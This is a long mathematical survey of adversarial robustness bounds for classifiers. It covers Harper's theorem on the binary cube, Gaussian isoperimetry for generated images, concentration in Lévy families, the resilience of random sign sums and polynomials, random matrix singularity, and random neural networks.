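The *binary cube* is the set of all 2ⁿ strings of n bits. For a set A of strings, let A_k be the set of all strings within Hamming distance k of A. A *Hamming ball* of radius r contains every string within distance r of some centre, so if A is such a ball, A_k is the ball of radius r + k around the same centre. Harper proved that balls grow least among sets of the same size. If A has at least as many members as a ball of radius r, then A_k has at least as many as a ball of radius r + k. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses Nigmatullin's 1967 refinement, which also covers sets whose sizes fall between those of two balls.

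With three bits, for example, the four strings that begin with 0 grow to the whole cube in one step. The ball of 000 and its three neighbours also has four strings, but it grows to only seven, because 111 is two flips away from the nearest string in the ball.

Let C be the set of inputs that receive one of the labels from a classifier on n bits, with n odd, and suppose C holds at most half the cube. The set A of inputs outside C is then at least as large as a ball of radius (n − 1)/2, which holds exactly half the cube. By Harper's theorem, A_k is at least as large as a ball of radius (n − 1)/2 + k. The inputs outside A_k are those in C that need more than k flips to leave C. Their share of the cube is therefore at most the probability of getting at least (n + 1)/2 + k heads in n fair coin tosses, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds by exp(−2k²/n).

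If C holds half the cube, at most a fraction 2exp(−2k²/n) of its members need more than k flips to leave C. The same bound holds for smaller classes. For these, the worst case is the set of strings with at least m ones, for some m above n/2. The fraction is then the probability that a random string has at least m + k ones, divided by the probability that it has at least m. This ratio falls as m rises, because the tail probability of the binomial distribution shrinks by a larger factor with each increase in m.

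With 10,001 bits, at most 2.2% of the members of such a class need more than 150 flips. The exact binomial probabilities lower this bound to 0.3%.

### Why majority vote is the hardest to fool

For odd n, the two classes of majority vote are Hamming balls around the all-zeros and all-ones strings, so Harper's inequality holds with equality for both classes and every k. Among all classifiers that give each label to half the inputs, majority vote therefore has the largest share of inputs with R(x) > k for every k. No such classifier, however large or nonlinear, has a higher mean R(x) than majority vote, whose mean is about 0.40√n.

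Erdős's theorem gave a lower bound of about 0.31√n for the mean when all weights are +1 or −1. An anti-concentration argument therefore can't yield a bound of higher order than √n, and even a perfect one would improve the constant by less than a third. The bounds are just as close for the most exposed inputs. With 10,001 bits, Erdős's theorem guarantees that 95% of inputs require more than 2 flips. Majority vote requires more than 3 for that share, and no balanced classifier can require more than 4.

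The limit depends on how evenly a classifier splits inputs between its two labels. A classifier that outputs 1 only if all of 100 bits are 1 gives the same label to every input except one. To change its label on a random input, an adversary must turn every 0 into a 1, which takes 50 flips on average, compared with about 4 for majority vote.

### The linear explanation and its critics

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. If every weight of a linear score is +1 or −1, changing each of the n coordinates by η in the direction of its weight raises the score by ηn. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the score of a random input typically lies about √n from its mean. A change of order 1/√n per coordinate is therefore enough to move the score by that distance,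 and in high dimensions such a change can be too small to see.

Fawzi and colleagues put the blame elsewhere in 2015, on classifiers that are not flexible enough for their task. Their main evidence was an upper bound for linear classifiers. Suppose two classes are equally common and have mean inputs m₁ and m₂, and all inputs lie within distance M of the origin. Let the classifier have threshold 0 and error rate e. Then

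E[R(x)] ≤ ‖m₁ − m₂‖₂/2 + 2Me.

To see this, scale w to length 1, so that R(x) = |w·x|, and let y be the true label, +1 or −1. On correctly labelled inputs, |w·x| equals y(w·x). On the others, |w·x| exceeds y(w·x) by 2|w·x|, which is at most 2M. So E[R(x)] is at most E[y(w·x)] + 2Me. The first term equals w·(m₁ − m₂)/2, which is at most half the distance between the means.

If two classes have nearly the same average image, no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust on them. In the tinted-lines example, the means differ by 2a√n, so the robustness of a perfectly accurate linear classifier is at most a√n. The classifier that adds up the pixels attains this limit.

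A quadratic score can be much more robust than a linear one. In a two-by-two image whose pixels are numbered so that x₁ and x₄ are opposite corners, as are x₂ and x₃, the score (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃) is 1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one, whatever the tint. The adversary can reach the boundary only by making two opposite corners equal, which takes a perturbation of length 1/√2, or about 0.71. With a tint of 0.02, a perturbation of length 0.04 is enough to defeat the best accurate linear classifier.

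Fawzi and colleagues also found that more flexible classifiers tended to be more robust when distinguishing handwritten fours from fives. The average perturbation needed to change the classifier's decision was 0.08 for the linear classifier, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.32 for the most flexible one they tried. Test error fell from 7% for the linear classifier to 0.5% for the most flexible one.

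Flexibility helps here because the two classes of images lie far apart, and the classifier can put its boundary in the empty space between them. Random bit inputs, by contrast, fill the whole cube, so every balanced boundary has to pass through them. By Harper's theorem, no balanced classifier, however flexible, can be more robust than a simple majority vote.

### Adversarial perturbations and random noise

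To change the label of a linear classifier, random noise has to be longer than R(x) by a factor of order √n. The constant depends on the chosen probability of changing the label. Noise of length η crosses the boundary with probability of about P(Z > √n·R(x)/η), where Z is a standard normal variable. For this probability to reach 1%, η has to be about 0.43√n·R(x). Fawzi and colleagues prove a version without approximation, in which the constant is 0.31.

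For standard Gaussian inputs and threshold 0, R(x) averages 0.80, so noise that changes 1% of labels has a length of roughly 0.34√n, or a third of the input's length, for any n.

If the boundary curved into a small sphere around x, noise in any direction would reach it at the same distance as the smallest adversarial perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* therefore measures curvature by the largest ball that can touch the boundary at every point, from either side, without crossing it. If this ball is large enough, an adversary who must stay within a random subspace of dimension m still needs a perturbation of order √(n/m)·R(x).

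For n = 10,000, m = 1,000 and two classes, a ball of radius 56R(x) is enough. The theorem then guarantees, with probability at least 80%, that the necessary length is between 2.6R(x) and 4.9R(x), compared with about 3.2R(x) for a flat boundary. The conditions are much stricter for pure noise, where m = 1, but the estimates still closely matched measurements on several deep networks, which suggests that the networks' boundaries are almost flat near typical images.

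These results relate two distances to the same boundary. They do not determine how far away a flexible classifier's boundary could be.

### Images from a Gaussian source

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* answered that question in 2018 for images that come from a *generator*. A generator is a function g, usually a neural network, that turns a vector z of d standard normal variables into an image g(z). The key tool is the Gaussian counterpart of Harper's theorem, which Christer Borell and, independently, Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved in the 1970s. If a set has probability Φ(a) under the standard normal distribution in any dimension, then the points within distance η of the set have probability at least Φ(a + η). The probability is exactly Φ(a + η) when the set is a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

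Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, and a classifier gives each of two labels to half the generated images. The vectors z whose images receive the second label form a set of probability 1/2. Those within η/L of this set have probability at least Φ(η/L), so vectors that have the first label and lie this close to the second have probability at least Φ(η/L) − 1/2. Moving z by η/L moves the image by at most η. Adding the same estimate for the other label gives

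P(R(x) ≤ η) ≥ 2Φ(η/L) − 1.

The average robustness distance is therefore at most 0.80L for any balanced classifier, while z has a typical length of about √d. If we scale the images to the same typical length, the relative perturbation is at most of order L/√d. Here d is the number of random variables that go into the generator, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

If no class holds more than half the images, at least 83% of images have an adversarial perturbation of length 2L or less, regardless of the number of classes. Much the same proof shows that a single perturbation can often fool two classifiers. If the classifiers disagree on a fraction δ of images, the guaranteed share of images with a perturbation that fools both drops by only 2δ, provided no class comes within δ of half the images.

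The paper also compared its limit with the robustness of trained networks. For a generator with d = 100 trained on photographs of house numbers, the limit means that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 36% of the average image's length. The most robust of three networks reached 1.4% on the same measure. For small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the limit was 10%, and a network trained to resist perturbations reached 0.2%. This kind of geometry therefore can't account for most of those networks' fragility.

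The proof doesn't require the classifier to be a machine, so the theorem also applies to a person who sorts the images into two equal groups. This means that if small changes never fool people, natural images can't come from a smooth generator of very high dimension.

### A changed label or an actual error

So far, the adversary has succeeded by changing h(x), the label the classifier gives to an input x. The true label is c(x). A perturbation that turns x into x′ causes a *changed label* if h(x′) differs from h(x), and an *actual error* if h(x′) differs from c(x′). If h is right about x and the perturbation is too small to alter the true label, a changed label is an actual error. It is usually safe to assume that a barely visible change to a photograph leaves its true label the same.

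On random bits, if the true labels c also split the cube in half, Harper's theorem applies to c as well as to the classifier h, so most inputs lie within a few multiples of √n flips of an input with a different true label. A classifier that changes its answer after that many flips may therefore be correct.

Diochnos and colleagues show that the two definitions can require very different numbers of flips. They study classifiers that output 1 only if all the bits on some list are 1. Suppose the list for h has 100 bits, and the list for the true label has only 10 of those bits. Changing the label of h takes 50 flips on average, because about half of the 100 bits are 0. Causing an actual error takes only about 5 flips, because it is almost always enough to set the 10 bits on the shorter list to 1, which makes the true label 1 while h still outputs 0. If the true label instead depends on the same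 100 bits as h, changing the label of h still takes 50 flips on average, but no number of flips can cause an actual error.

The bounds that Fawzi and co-authors published in 2015, 2016 and 2018 all concern perturbations that change the classifier's label. Diochnos and colleagues argue that the standard definition should instead require an actual error, and their main theorem uses that definition.

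Let the *error region* be the set of all inputs on which h is wrong, and suppose it contains 1% of the cube. By Harper's theorem, the error region grows at least as fast as a ball of the same size. The radius of such a ball is about n/2 − 1.16√n, since the number of ones in a random string has standard deviation √n/2 and 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. Adding 1.17√n to the radius makes the ball cover more than half the cube for large n. An adversary can therefore raise the error rate from 1% to 50% with 1.17√n flips per input, and to 99% with 2.34√n. For 10,000 bits, this is 117 and 234 flips. Hoeffding's inequality gives bounds of 1.52√n and 3.04√n that hold for every n.

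This theorem requires that the classifier already makes some mistakes. It holds for any true labels, and the classifier need not be balanced.

### Lévy families and other input spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, by the same three authors, replaces the cube with any space in which distances and probabilities are defined. Its *concentration function* α(b) is the largest share of the space that can lie more than b away from a set containing at least half of the space. (This is not the Lévy concentration function Q, which measures the probability of an interval.) In a *normal Lévy family*, with distances scaled so that two random points are typically about 1 apart, α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) for constants k₁ and k₂. Lévy noticed this behaviour on high-dimensional spheres. Gaussian vectors, random points in a solid cube and random permutations also have it.

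Suppose the error region has probability ε and b₁ satisfies α(b₁) < ε. If at most half of all inputs were within b₁ of the error region, the rest would form a set S of probability at least 1/2. The inputs more than b₁ from S would then have probability less than ε, so some point in the error region would be within b₁ of S. This contradicts the definition of S, so more than half of all inputs are within b₁ of an error. It follows that, for any further distance b₂, all but a fraction of at most α(b₂) of inputs are within b₁ + b₂ of an error. In a normal Lévy family, b₁ and b₂ are both of order 1/√n for any fixed error rate. On the binary cube, where a distance of 1 corresponds to about n flips, this is again of order √n flips.

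The most general example is a vector of n independent coordinates, each with any distribution whatever, under Hamming distance. Here a short proof bounds the mean distance a from a random input to an error region of probability ε. Changing one coordinate changes this distance by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality says that such a quantity falls below its mean by b or more with probability at most exp(−2b²/n). The distance is 0, and so falls below its mean by a, exactly when the input is in the error region. Therefore ε ≤ exp(−2a²/n), or

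a ≤ √(n·ln(1/ε)/2).

At an error rate of 1%, the adversary needs to change at most 1.52√n coordinates on average, whether the coordinates are bits or pixels with a continuous range of brightness. To force the adversary to change an average of 1,000 coordinates of 10,000, a classifier would need an error rate of at most e^(−200), which in practice means making no errors.

Independence is an unrealistic assumption for photographs, whose neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced it with a limit on how densely a class can crowd into one part of the space. Suppose every pixel lies between 0 and 1 and the images of some class have a probability density of at most U, where the uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier gives this class's label to at most half the cube's volume, then a random image of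 the class is already misclassified, or can be pushed to another label by a change of 2-norm at most η, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πη²)/(2πη).

This success criterion compares the new label with the original image's true label. It falls between checking whether the label changed and checking whether the classifier made an actual error.

The bound follows from the Gaussian theorem. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector gives a uniformly random image, and this map is a generator with L = 0.40 because the slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π). If a set fills half the cube's volume, the points farther than η from it therefore make up at most a fraction 1 − Φ(√(2π)·η) of the cube. Under the density limit, the probability of drawing one of these points is at most U times that fraction. The same generator shows that a balanced classifier on uniformly random grey images has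 an average robustness distance of at most 1/π, or 0.32, for any number of pixels. By Ball's theorem, the average distance is at least 0.177 for every linear classifier on those images.

If U is 100,000, at least 97% of the class is either already misclassified or within distance 2 of a point with another label. For comparison, a uniformly random image of 10,000 pixels has a length of about 58. But U can be far larger than 100,000. Suppose one class consists of dark n-pixel images, with every pixel uniform between 0 and 1/2, and the other of bright ones, with every pixel uniform between 1/2 and 1. Each class then has density 2ⁿ. A classifier that adds up the pixels and compares the sum with n/2 makes no mistakes, and for 10,000 pixels a typical image is 25 away from its boundary.

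## An adversary who flips random signs, 2016 to 2025

When a single weight dominates a linear classifier on random signs, an adversary can change the label of any input by flipping one sign. In 2016 Bandeira and colleagues studied an adversary who must instead make the weighted sum exactly equal to a chosen value. This task is difficult for every choice of nonzero weights.

### Hitting an exact value

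Let S = a₁ε₁ + … + aₙεₙ be a sum of random signs with nonzero real weights, and let v be any real number. The *resilience* of a sign vector with respect to v is the smallest number of signs an adversary must flip to make S equal v, or infinity if no choice of signs gives v. By Erdős's theorem, S already equals v with probability at most about 0.80/√n, so the resilience is rarely zero. Bandeira and colleagues asked how large it typically is for the worst weights and the worst target, and began with four examples.

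If all the weights are 1 and n is even, reaching zero takes about 0.40√n flips on average, as for majority vote.

The weights 1, 2, …, n give the same order. S takes any one value with probability at most of order n^(−3/2), by the theorem of Sárközy and Szemerédi. Flipping k signs changes S by an even number between −2kn and 2kn, so k flips can reach v only if S starts at one of 2kn + 1 values. This has probability at most of order k/√n, so the typical resilience is at least of order √n.

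With weights 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹, exactly one sign vector produces each attainable value. The resilience is then the Hamming distance from a random vector to a fixed one, which is close to n/2. For n = 10,000 it is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50.

In the last example, 9,985 of the weights are 1 and the other 15 are 1, 2, 4, …, 2¹⁴. By choosing the signs of these 15 weights, the adversary can produce any odd number between −32,767 and 32,767. The other 9,985 terms always add up to an odd number in that range, so the adversary can bring the total to zero with at most 15 flips, whatever the input. The average is at most 7.5 flips, because each of the 15 signs is already right half the time. For general n, the same construction needs at most about log₂ n flips, so changing a few weights reduces the resilience from order √n to order log n.

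### When one flip is enough

Let q_k be the largest probability, over all nonzero weights and all targets, that the sum can be made to equal the target by flipping at most k signs. Erdős proved that q₀ is of order 1/√n, but his proof does not extend to q₁ because it uses only the fact that no set in a certain family contains another. Bandeira and colleagues cite a construction by Füredi, Kahn and Kleitman of such a family for which a constant share of all subsets can be turned into a member by adding or removing at most one element. Any proof that q₁ tends to zero must therefore use the fact that the family comes from a sum.

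The proof that q₁ is at most of order n^(−1/6) uses the number g of different absolute values among the weights. One flip changes S by plus or minus twice one of these values, so the adversary can succeed only if S starts at one of at most 2g + 1 numbers. By Erdős's theorem, this has probability at most of order g/√n, which is a good bound if g is small.

If g is large, we pick one weight of each size and fix all the other signs. These g weights are distinct, so by the theorem of Sárközy and Szemerédi their signed sum equals any given value with probability at most of order g^(−3/2). Multiplying by 2g + 1 gives a bound of order 1/√g. When g is n^(1/3), both bounds are of order n^(−1/6). For any other g, one of them is smaller than that.

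Some weights attain this order. For n = 10,000, one example is the weights 1, 2, …, 21 together with 9,979 more weights equal to 1. If S is 2j for some j up to 21, and the weight j has a plus sign, flipping that sign makes the sum zero. By a normal approximation, at most one flip is needed to reach zero for about 16% of inputs, compared with 2.4% when all weights are equal. A longer run of distinct weights would cover a wider range of sums, but it would also raise the variance. The squares of 1, 2, …, g add up to about g³/3, which exceeds the variance contributed by the weights equal to 1 once g is well above n^(1/3).

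### More than one flip

For larger k, the proof separates abnormally large weights from the rest. We may assume all weights are positive. We pick the largest weight, then the largest one that is at most half the previous pick, and so on.

If this produces more than (k + 1)·log₂ n picks, the picked terms alone take so many equally likely values that each has probability below n^(−k−1). There are at most n^k ways to choose the flips, and flipping signs in fixed positions leaves the distribution of a random sign vector unchanged. Adding up the probabilities for all the choices (a union bound) shows that the adversary succeeds with probability below 1/n. The powers of two are an extreme case.

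Suppose instead that there are fewer picks, and fix a number f > 1. Go down the picks until one is at most σ/f, where σ is the standard deviation of the sum of that weight and all smaller ones. The weights above this pick are the abnormally large ones. For each earlier pick a, at most 4f² weights lie between a/2 and a, because more would push the value of σ at a above fa. So at most 4(k + 1)f²·log₂ n weights are abnormally large.

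An adversary who flips only the remaining signs can move S by at most 2kσ/f. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, S starts within that distance of v with probability at most of order k/f, whatever the signs of the large weights.

An adversary who flips ℓ of the large weights has at most (4(k + 1)f²·log₂ n)^ℓ ways to choose them. After each choice, the remaining weights present the same problem with k − ℓ flips, which is where the recursion comes in. For fixed k, and ignoring constants and logarithms, q_k is therefore at most

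1/f + f²·q_(k−1) + f⁴·q_(k−2) + … + f^(2k)·q₀.

We can choose f freely. With f = q_(k−1)^(−1/3), the first two terms both equal q_(k−1)^(1/3), and the later ones are smaller. Each additional flip therefore takes at most the cube root of the probability. Since q₀ is of order n^(−1/2), we get

q_k ≤ n^(−1/(2·3^k)) up to powers of log n.

Bandeira and colleagues also found weights that attain this exponent for every fixed k. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound falls to 10% at n = 10⁶ for one flip, 10¹⁸ for two flips and 10⁵⁴ for three.

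The bound tends to zero as long as 3^k is small compared with log n. Tracking the errors as k grows gives the main theorem. For every fixed ε > 0, every choice of nonzero weights and every target, the resilience is at least (1 − ε)·log₃ log n with probability tending to 1. The function log₃ log n grows extremely slowly, from about 2 at n = 10,000 to about 5 at n = 10¹⁰⁰. The theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of flips at these sizes.

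### Weights that are easy to steer

The lower bound is sharp, even though all four examples need at least order log n flips in the worst case. For some weights, the adversary can reach zero with (1 + ε)·log₃ log n flips for almost every input.

The construction refines the example with powers of two. An *additive basis* of order h up to N is a set of numbers such that every whole number from 1 to N is a sum of at most h different members. If the weights include such a basis and the sum S is an even number between −2N and 2N, the adversary can write |S|/2 as a sum of at most h members and flip their signs. This brings the sum to zero if the chosen weights have the same sign as S. The construction includes about log₂ n copies of each member so that suitable signs are available.

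A basis of low order needs more members or larger ones, which add random terms to S and can push it out of the range the basis covers. The sum of their squares should therefore be small. For N = 1,000, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 form a basis of order 1. With random signs, their sum has a standard deviation of about 18,300, so it usually lies far outside the range from −2,000 to 2,000. The 203 numbers 1, 2, …, 200, 400, 600 and 800 form a basis of order 2, because every number up to 1,000 is a multiple of 200 plus a remainder. Their signed sum has a standard deviation of about 1,960.

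We can repeat the step by replacing the multiples of 200 with a basis of their own. Bandeira and colleagues adapted this idea from a 1937 paper by Rohrbach and showed that some basis of order h has a sum of squares of at most

10^h·N^(2 + 2/(3^h − 1)).

The exponent is 3 for h = 1, 2.25 for h = 2 and about 2.08 for h = 3. When h is slightly above log₃ log n, the sum of squares is within a factor of (log n)^O(1) of N². A second, much shorter basis and a few large weights, each twice the previous one, make up for this factor and together need far fewer than log₃ log n further flips.

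Bandeira and colleagues sketch a different construction, suggested by Svante Janson and Joel Spencer. Most weights are 1, but there are also several copies of √n/i for each i up to n^0.2, and several copies of every whole number up to n^0.3. If |S| is about √n/i, flipping the sign of a suitable weight leaves a remainder of about √n/i², so each flip roughly squares i. After about log₂ log n flips, the remainder is small enough for one last flip to remove it. This count is slightly more than log₃ log n, but the construction shows how a double logarithm can arise.

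We don't know whether every set of weights with such low resilience must have this kind of layered structure. We also don't fully know what happens when k is very close to log₃ log n, where the worst-case probability of success rises from 0 to 1.

### Hitting a value and crossing a threshold

R(x) counts reaching the decision boundary as a success, so in Hamming distance it is at most the resilience of x with respect to the threshold b. The reverse inequality can fail, because an adversary may be able to cross b easily without being able to land exactly on it.

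The table compares the two tasks for 10,000 weights. The threshold is always zero. The target is also zero, except when the weights are powers of two. Their sum is always odd, so we use a target of 1.

| Weights | Flips to hit the target | Flips to change the label or reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | About 40 on average | About 40 on average |
| 1, 2, …, 10,000 | About 24 on average | About 24 on average |
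| 1, 2, 4, …, 2⁹⁹⁹⁹ | About 5,000 | 1 |
| 9,985 ones, and 1, 2, …, 2¹⁴ | At most 15 | Almost always 1 |

In the third row, the largest weight alone decides the label, so changing the label is as easy as possible, even though hitting an exact value is as hard as it could reasonably be.

The theorem about log₃ log n therefore gives no lower bound on R(x). For classifiers with arbitrary weights, the only lower bound that holds for every input off the boundary is one flip. But the constructions with low resilience also give low R(x), because any set of flips that hits b also reaches the boundary.

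The proof still gives a useful result for classifiers with very unequal weights. If the adversary can't flip the coordinates with abnormally large weights, the label is about as hard to change as it is with equal weights. Let m be the largest remaining absolute weight divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of remaining weights. Applying the Berry–Esseen bound for each fixed choice of the signs the adversary can't flip shows that, whatever the threshold, k flips can change the label or reach the boundary for at most a fraction (1.6k + 1.12)·m of inputs.

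In the table's last example, protecting the 15 powers of two makes m about 0.01, and the formula gives an upper bound of 17% on the share of inputs for which ten flips are enough. The actual share is only 0.06%, because the score has to start at one of the 21 even numbers from −20 to 20, and each has a probability of 1 in 32,768. An adversary with access to all 10,000 coordinates can change almost every label with one flip. Defending 15 of those coordinates would make this classifier much harder to fool than majority vote.

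### Polynomials and bilinear forms

Aigner-Horev and colleagues extended the question to polynomials of random signs in a paper that they first released in 2024 and later revised. Let F be a polynomial in which no variable occurs twice in the same monomial. Their bound uses three quantities:

- Δ is the largest number of monomials that share any one variable.
- A is the largest absolute value of a coefficient.
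- B measures the weight of the monomials that have no variables in common. A set of such monomials is called a *matching*. For each matching, take the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, and let B be the largest result.

Their proposition says that for some constant C, every target and every k ≥ 1, the resilience is at most k with probability at most

C·k·Δ·A/B.

The first half of the proof bounds how far k flips can move the score. Flipping a variable changes only the monomials that contain it, each by at most 2A, so k flips move the score by at most 2kΔA. If k flips can bring the score to v, it must already be within 2kΔA of v. The same is true if k flips can push the score across v, so this method bounds R(x) as well as the resilience.

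The second half needs an anti-concentration bound for F, and the published argument for it has a gap. It fixes all the variables outside a matching, treats what is left as a weighted sum of independent signs, and applies the Kolmogorov–Rogozin inequality. This works if the other monomials contain none of the matching's variables, but not in general. The polynomial (1 + x₁)(x₁ + … + xₙ), which Kwan and Sauermann used as a warning, is a counterexample to the intermediate bound. Its n single-variable monomials form a matching, so the bound would give every value a probability of at most order 1/√n, but the polynomial is zero for at least half of all inputs.

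This example doesn't contradict the proposition itself, because x₁ occurs in n monomials, and the factor Δ = n makes the final bound greater than 1 for large n. For polynomials of fixed degree d, Grebennikov's 2026 theorem can fill the gap in an important case. Under its assumptions, combining it with the speed limit gives a bound of C_d·k·Δ·A/√r, where r is the number of disjoint monomials of degree d and C_d depends only on d.

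One simple case in which the original proof is complete is the score x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ, where all 2n variables are random signs. Every variable occurs in one monomial, so Δ and A are 1. The n monomials form a matching, so B is √n and the bound is Ck/√n. The typical resilience is thus at least of order √n. This is the right order for the target zero when n is even, because the products xᵢyᵢ are independent random signs and flipping xᵢ reverses one of them, so the adversary's task is the same as for a majority vote among n voters.

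If we give these monomials the coefficients 1, 2, 4, …, 2ⁿ⁻¹ instead, A/B is close to 0.87 for every n, and the proposition gives no useful bound. The resilience is still about n/2, but no method that also bounds R(x) could give this value, because one flip always changes the label at threshold zero. Aigner-Horev and colleagues ask whether the least common denominator could capture the resilience of such weights.

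When each variable occurs in many monomials, the speed limit 2kΔA is too pessimistic because it assumes that all their contributions have the same sign. Aigner-Horev and colleagues instead use the typical effect of a flip for a *bilinear form*, the score xᵀMy of two independent sign vectors x and y. Flipping xᵢ changes the score by twice the absolute value of the i-th coordinate of My. For random y, this coordinate is a sum of random signs weighted by the entries in row i of M, so its typical size is the Euclidean length of that row. Because the signed entries partly cancel, the effect is usually much smaller than if their absolute values were added.

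The theorem also requires M to have a large *stable rank*, which is the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. Take an n × n *Hadamard matrix*, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular to each other. It stretches every vector by exactly √n, so its stable rank is n²/n = n. The theorem then says that k flips reach any given value with probability at most of order

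k·√(log n/n) + k²/n,

plus a term that is exponentially small in n. So the adversary typically needs at least order √(n/log n) flips. The general proposition says nothing here, because Δ is n and B is only √n.

When the threshold is zero, an adversary who only wants to change the label needs about that many flips. The score typically has size n, and the largest coordinates of My have size about √(n·log n), so flipping the corresponding coordinates of x moves the score past zero after on the order of √(n/log n) flips.

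The dense example in the paper is a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else, but the theorem doesn't cover it. This matrix stretches the all-ones vector by a factor of n − 1, so its stable rank is close to 1 and the exponential term is not small. For quadratic forms xᵀMx, the proof adds a decoupling step, which replaces most of the bound with its fourth root. The guaranteed number of flips keeps the same order, but the probability of failure shrinks more slowly.

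### Making a random matrix singular

Work on resilience began when Van Vu asked, in the survey *Random Discrete Matrices* (2008), how many entries of an n × n matrix of random signs an adversary must flip to make it singular. A square matrix is *singular* if its rows are linearly dependent, or equivalently if its determinant is zero. The determinant is a polynomial of degree n in the n² entries, so Vu's question is about the resilience of this polynomial with respect to zero.

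If the adversary may change only one row, the question reduces to the linear problem. If the other n − 1 rows are linearly independent, they determine a direction w perpendicular to all of them. The matrix is then singular exactly when the remaining row x satisfies w·x = 0, so the number of flips needed to make it singular is the resilience of x for the weights w.

An adversary can always make an n × n sign matrix singular with at most n/2 flips. Any two rows either agree or disagree in at least half of their positions, so changing at most n/2 entries of one row makes it equal or opposite to the other. Vu conjectured, and restated in *Recent progress in combinatorial random matrix theory* (2020), that for a random sign matrix the smallest number of flips is (1/2 + o(1))n with probability tending to 1, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows.

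The known lower bound for square matrices comes from the probability that a random sign matrix is singular before any signs are flipped. Konstantin Tikhomirov proved in 2020 that this probability is (1/2 + o(1))ⁿ. Hu, Song and Wu (2026), in *Sharp singularity asymptotics for discrete random matrices*, sharpened this to (2 + o(1))·n²·2⁻ⁿ, which is also the asymptotic probability that two rows or two columns are equal or opposite.

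By the same union bound as for a sign vector, the probability that some choice of at most k flips makes the matrix singular is at most the number of choices times the singularity probability. There are at most (en²/k)^k choices, where e is the base of the natural logarithm, and the product tends to zero if k is slightly below n/log₂ n. For n = 10,000, if the asymptotic formula is accurate at that size, this rules out singularity after 500 flips, while the conjectured number needed is about 5,000. The formula of Hu and colleagues barely improves the result, because the factor of log n comes from the number of choices the adversary has, not from uncertainty about the singularity probability.

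A matrix with somewhat more columns than rows is easier to analyze. Its rows are dependent only if they all lie in a subspace whose dimension is several less than the number of columns, which is much less likely. *Resilience of the Rank of Random Matrices* (Ferber, Luh and McKinley, 2019) considers n rows and m columns, with m ≥ n + n^(1−ε/6) for a fixed ε > 0. It shows that, with probability tending to 1, the rows remain independent after any (1 − ε)m/2 flips. This is asymptotically optimal, since m/2 flips can always make two rows equal or opposite.

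The number of extra columns becomes negligible compared with n only when the matrix is enormous. With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 rows, the condition requires about 18,600 columns. The square case was still open when Aigner-Horev and colleagues revised their paper in December 2025.

Vu also conjectured that, with probability tending to 1, no combination of flips on the diagonal makes a random sign matrix singular. The formula of Hu and colleagues implies that, on average, about 2n² of the 2ⁿ possible combinations give a singular matrix, so a union bound can't prove the conjecture. The average is this large mainly because of very rare matrices in which two rows or two columns are equal or opposite apart from a diagonal entry in each. For such a matrix, a quarter of all diagonal combinations give a singular matrix.

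Changing the sign of the determinant takes far fewer flips than making it zero. If all rows except one are fixed, the determinant is a linear score of the remaining row, with threshold zero. Reversing every sign in that row reverses the sign of the score, so the two labels are equally common. By Harper's theorem, the adversary then needs at most about 0.40√n flips on average to change the sign or reach zero. For large n, the union bound already shows that making the determinant zero typically takes at least order n/log n flips.

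## Networks with random weights, 2018 to 2026

From 2018, several groups of researchers fixed the input, drew all the weights of a neural network at random and studied how far the input typically lies from the decision boundary. The anti-concentration comes from the weights, so the results hold for any input, but they describe untrained networks.

### Why the score is nearly normal

A neural network computes its score in layers. In a fully connected network, each *neuron* takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias and applies a fixed *activation function* to the result. The most common activation function is the *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer is a plain weighted sum with a single output, the score f(x). The layers before it are called *hidden layers*.

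In a random network, the weights are independent normal variables with mean 0. Their variance is usually a constant divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, which keeps signals roughly the same size from layer to layer.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons without biases, the j-th neuron outputs aⱼ(x), and the output weights have variance 2/k. If we draw the hidden weights and hold them fixed, only the output weights are random. The score at x is then exactly normal with variance (2/k)·Σaⱼ(x)², and the scores at x and y are jointly normal with covariance (2/k)·Σaⱼ(x)aⱼ(y). Both expressions are averages over k independent neurons, so for large k they hardly depend on the values drawn for the hidden weights. The scores at any finite set of inputs are therefore close to jointly normal even when all the weights are random.

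A random function is a *Gaussian process* if its values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. If its mean is zero, its covariances determine it completely. The same argument works layer by layer for deeper networks. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* credits work from the 1990s for the case of one hidden layer and a 2019 paper by Greg Yang for the extension to practically all existing architectures.

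When all inputs have squared length n, as sign vectors do, the covariance depends only on the angle between them:

E[f(x)f(y)] = V·F(x·y/n), with F(1) = 1.

V is the variance of the score, and F is the correlation between two scores. For a linear classifier with random weights, F(t) is simply t. In a ReLU network without biases, each hidden layer applies the function

Ψ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + (π − arccos t)·t)/π,

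so with two hidden layers F(t) is Ψ(Ψ(t)). Since Ψ(t) is never less than t, the scores are at least as strongly correlated as the inputs. Two independent random sign vectors are nearly perpendicular, so t is close to 0. Their scores have a correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.49 with two and 0.87 with ten. A very deep random ReLU network gives almost the same score to all inputs of the same length.

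### From a normal score to a distance

For a fixed input x, the normal density gives

P(|f(x)| ≤ t) ≤ 0.80t/√V.

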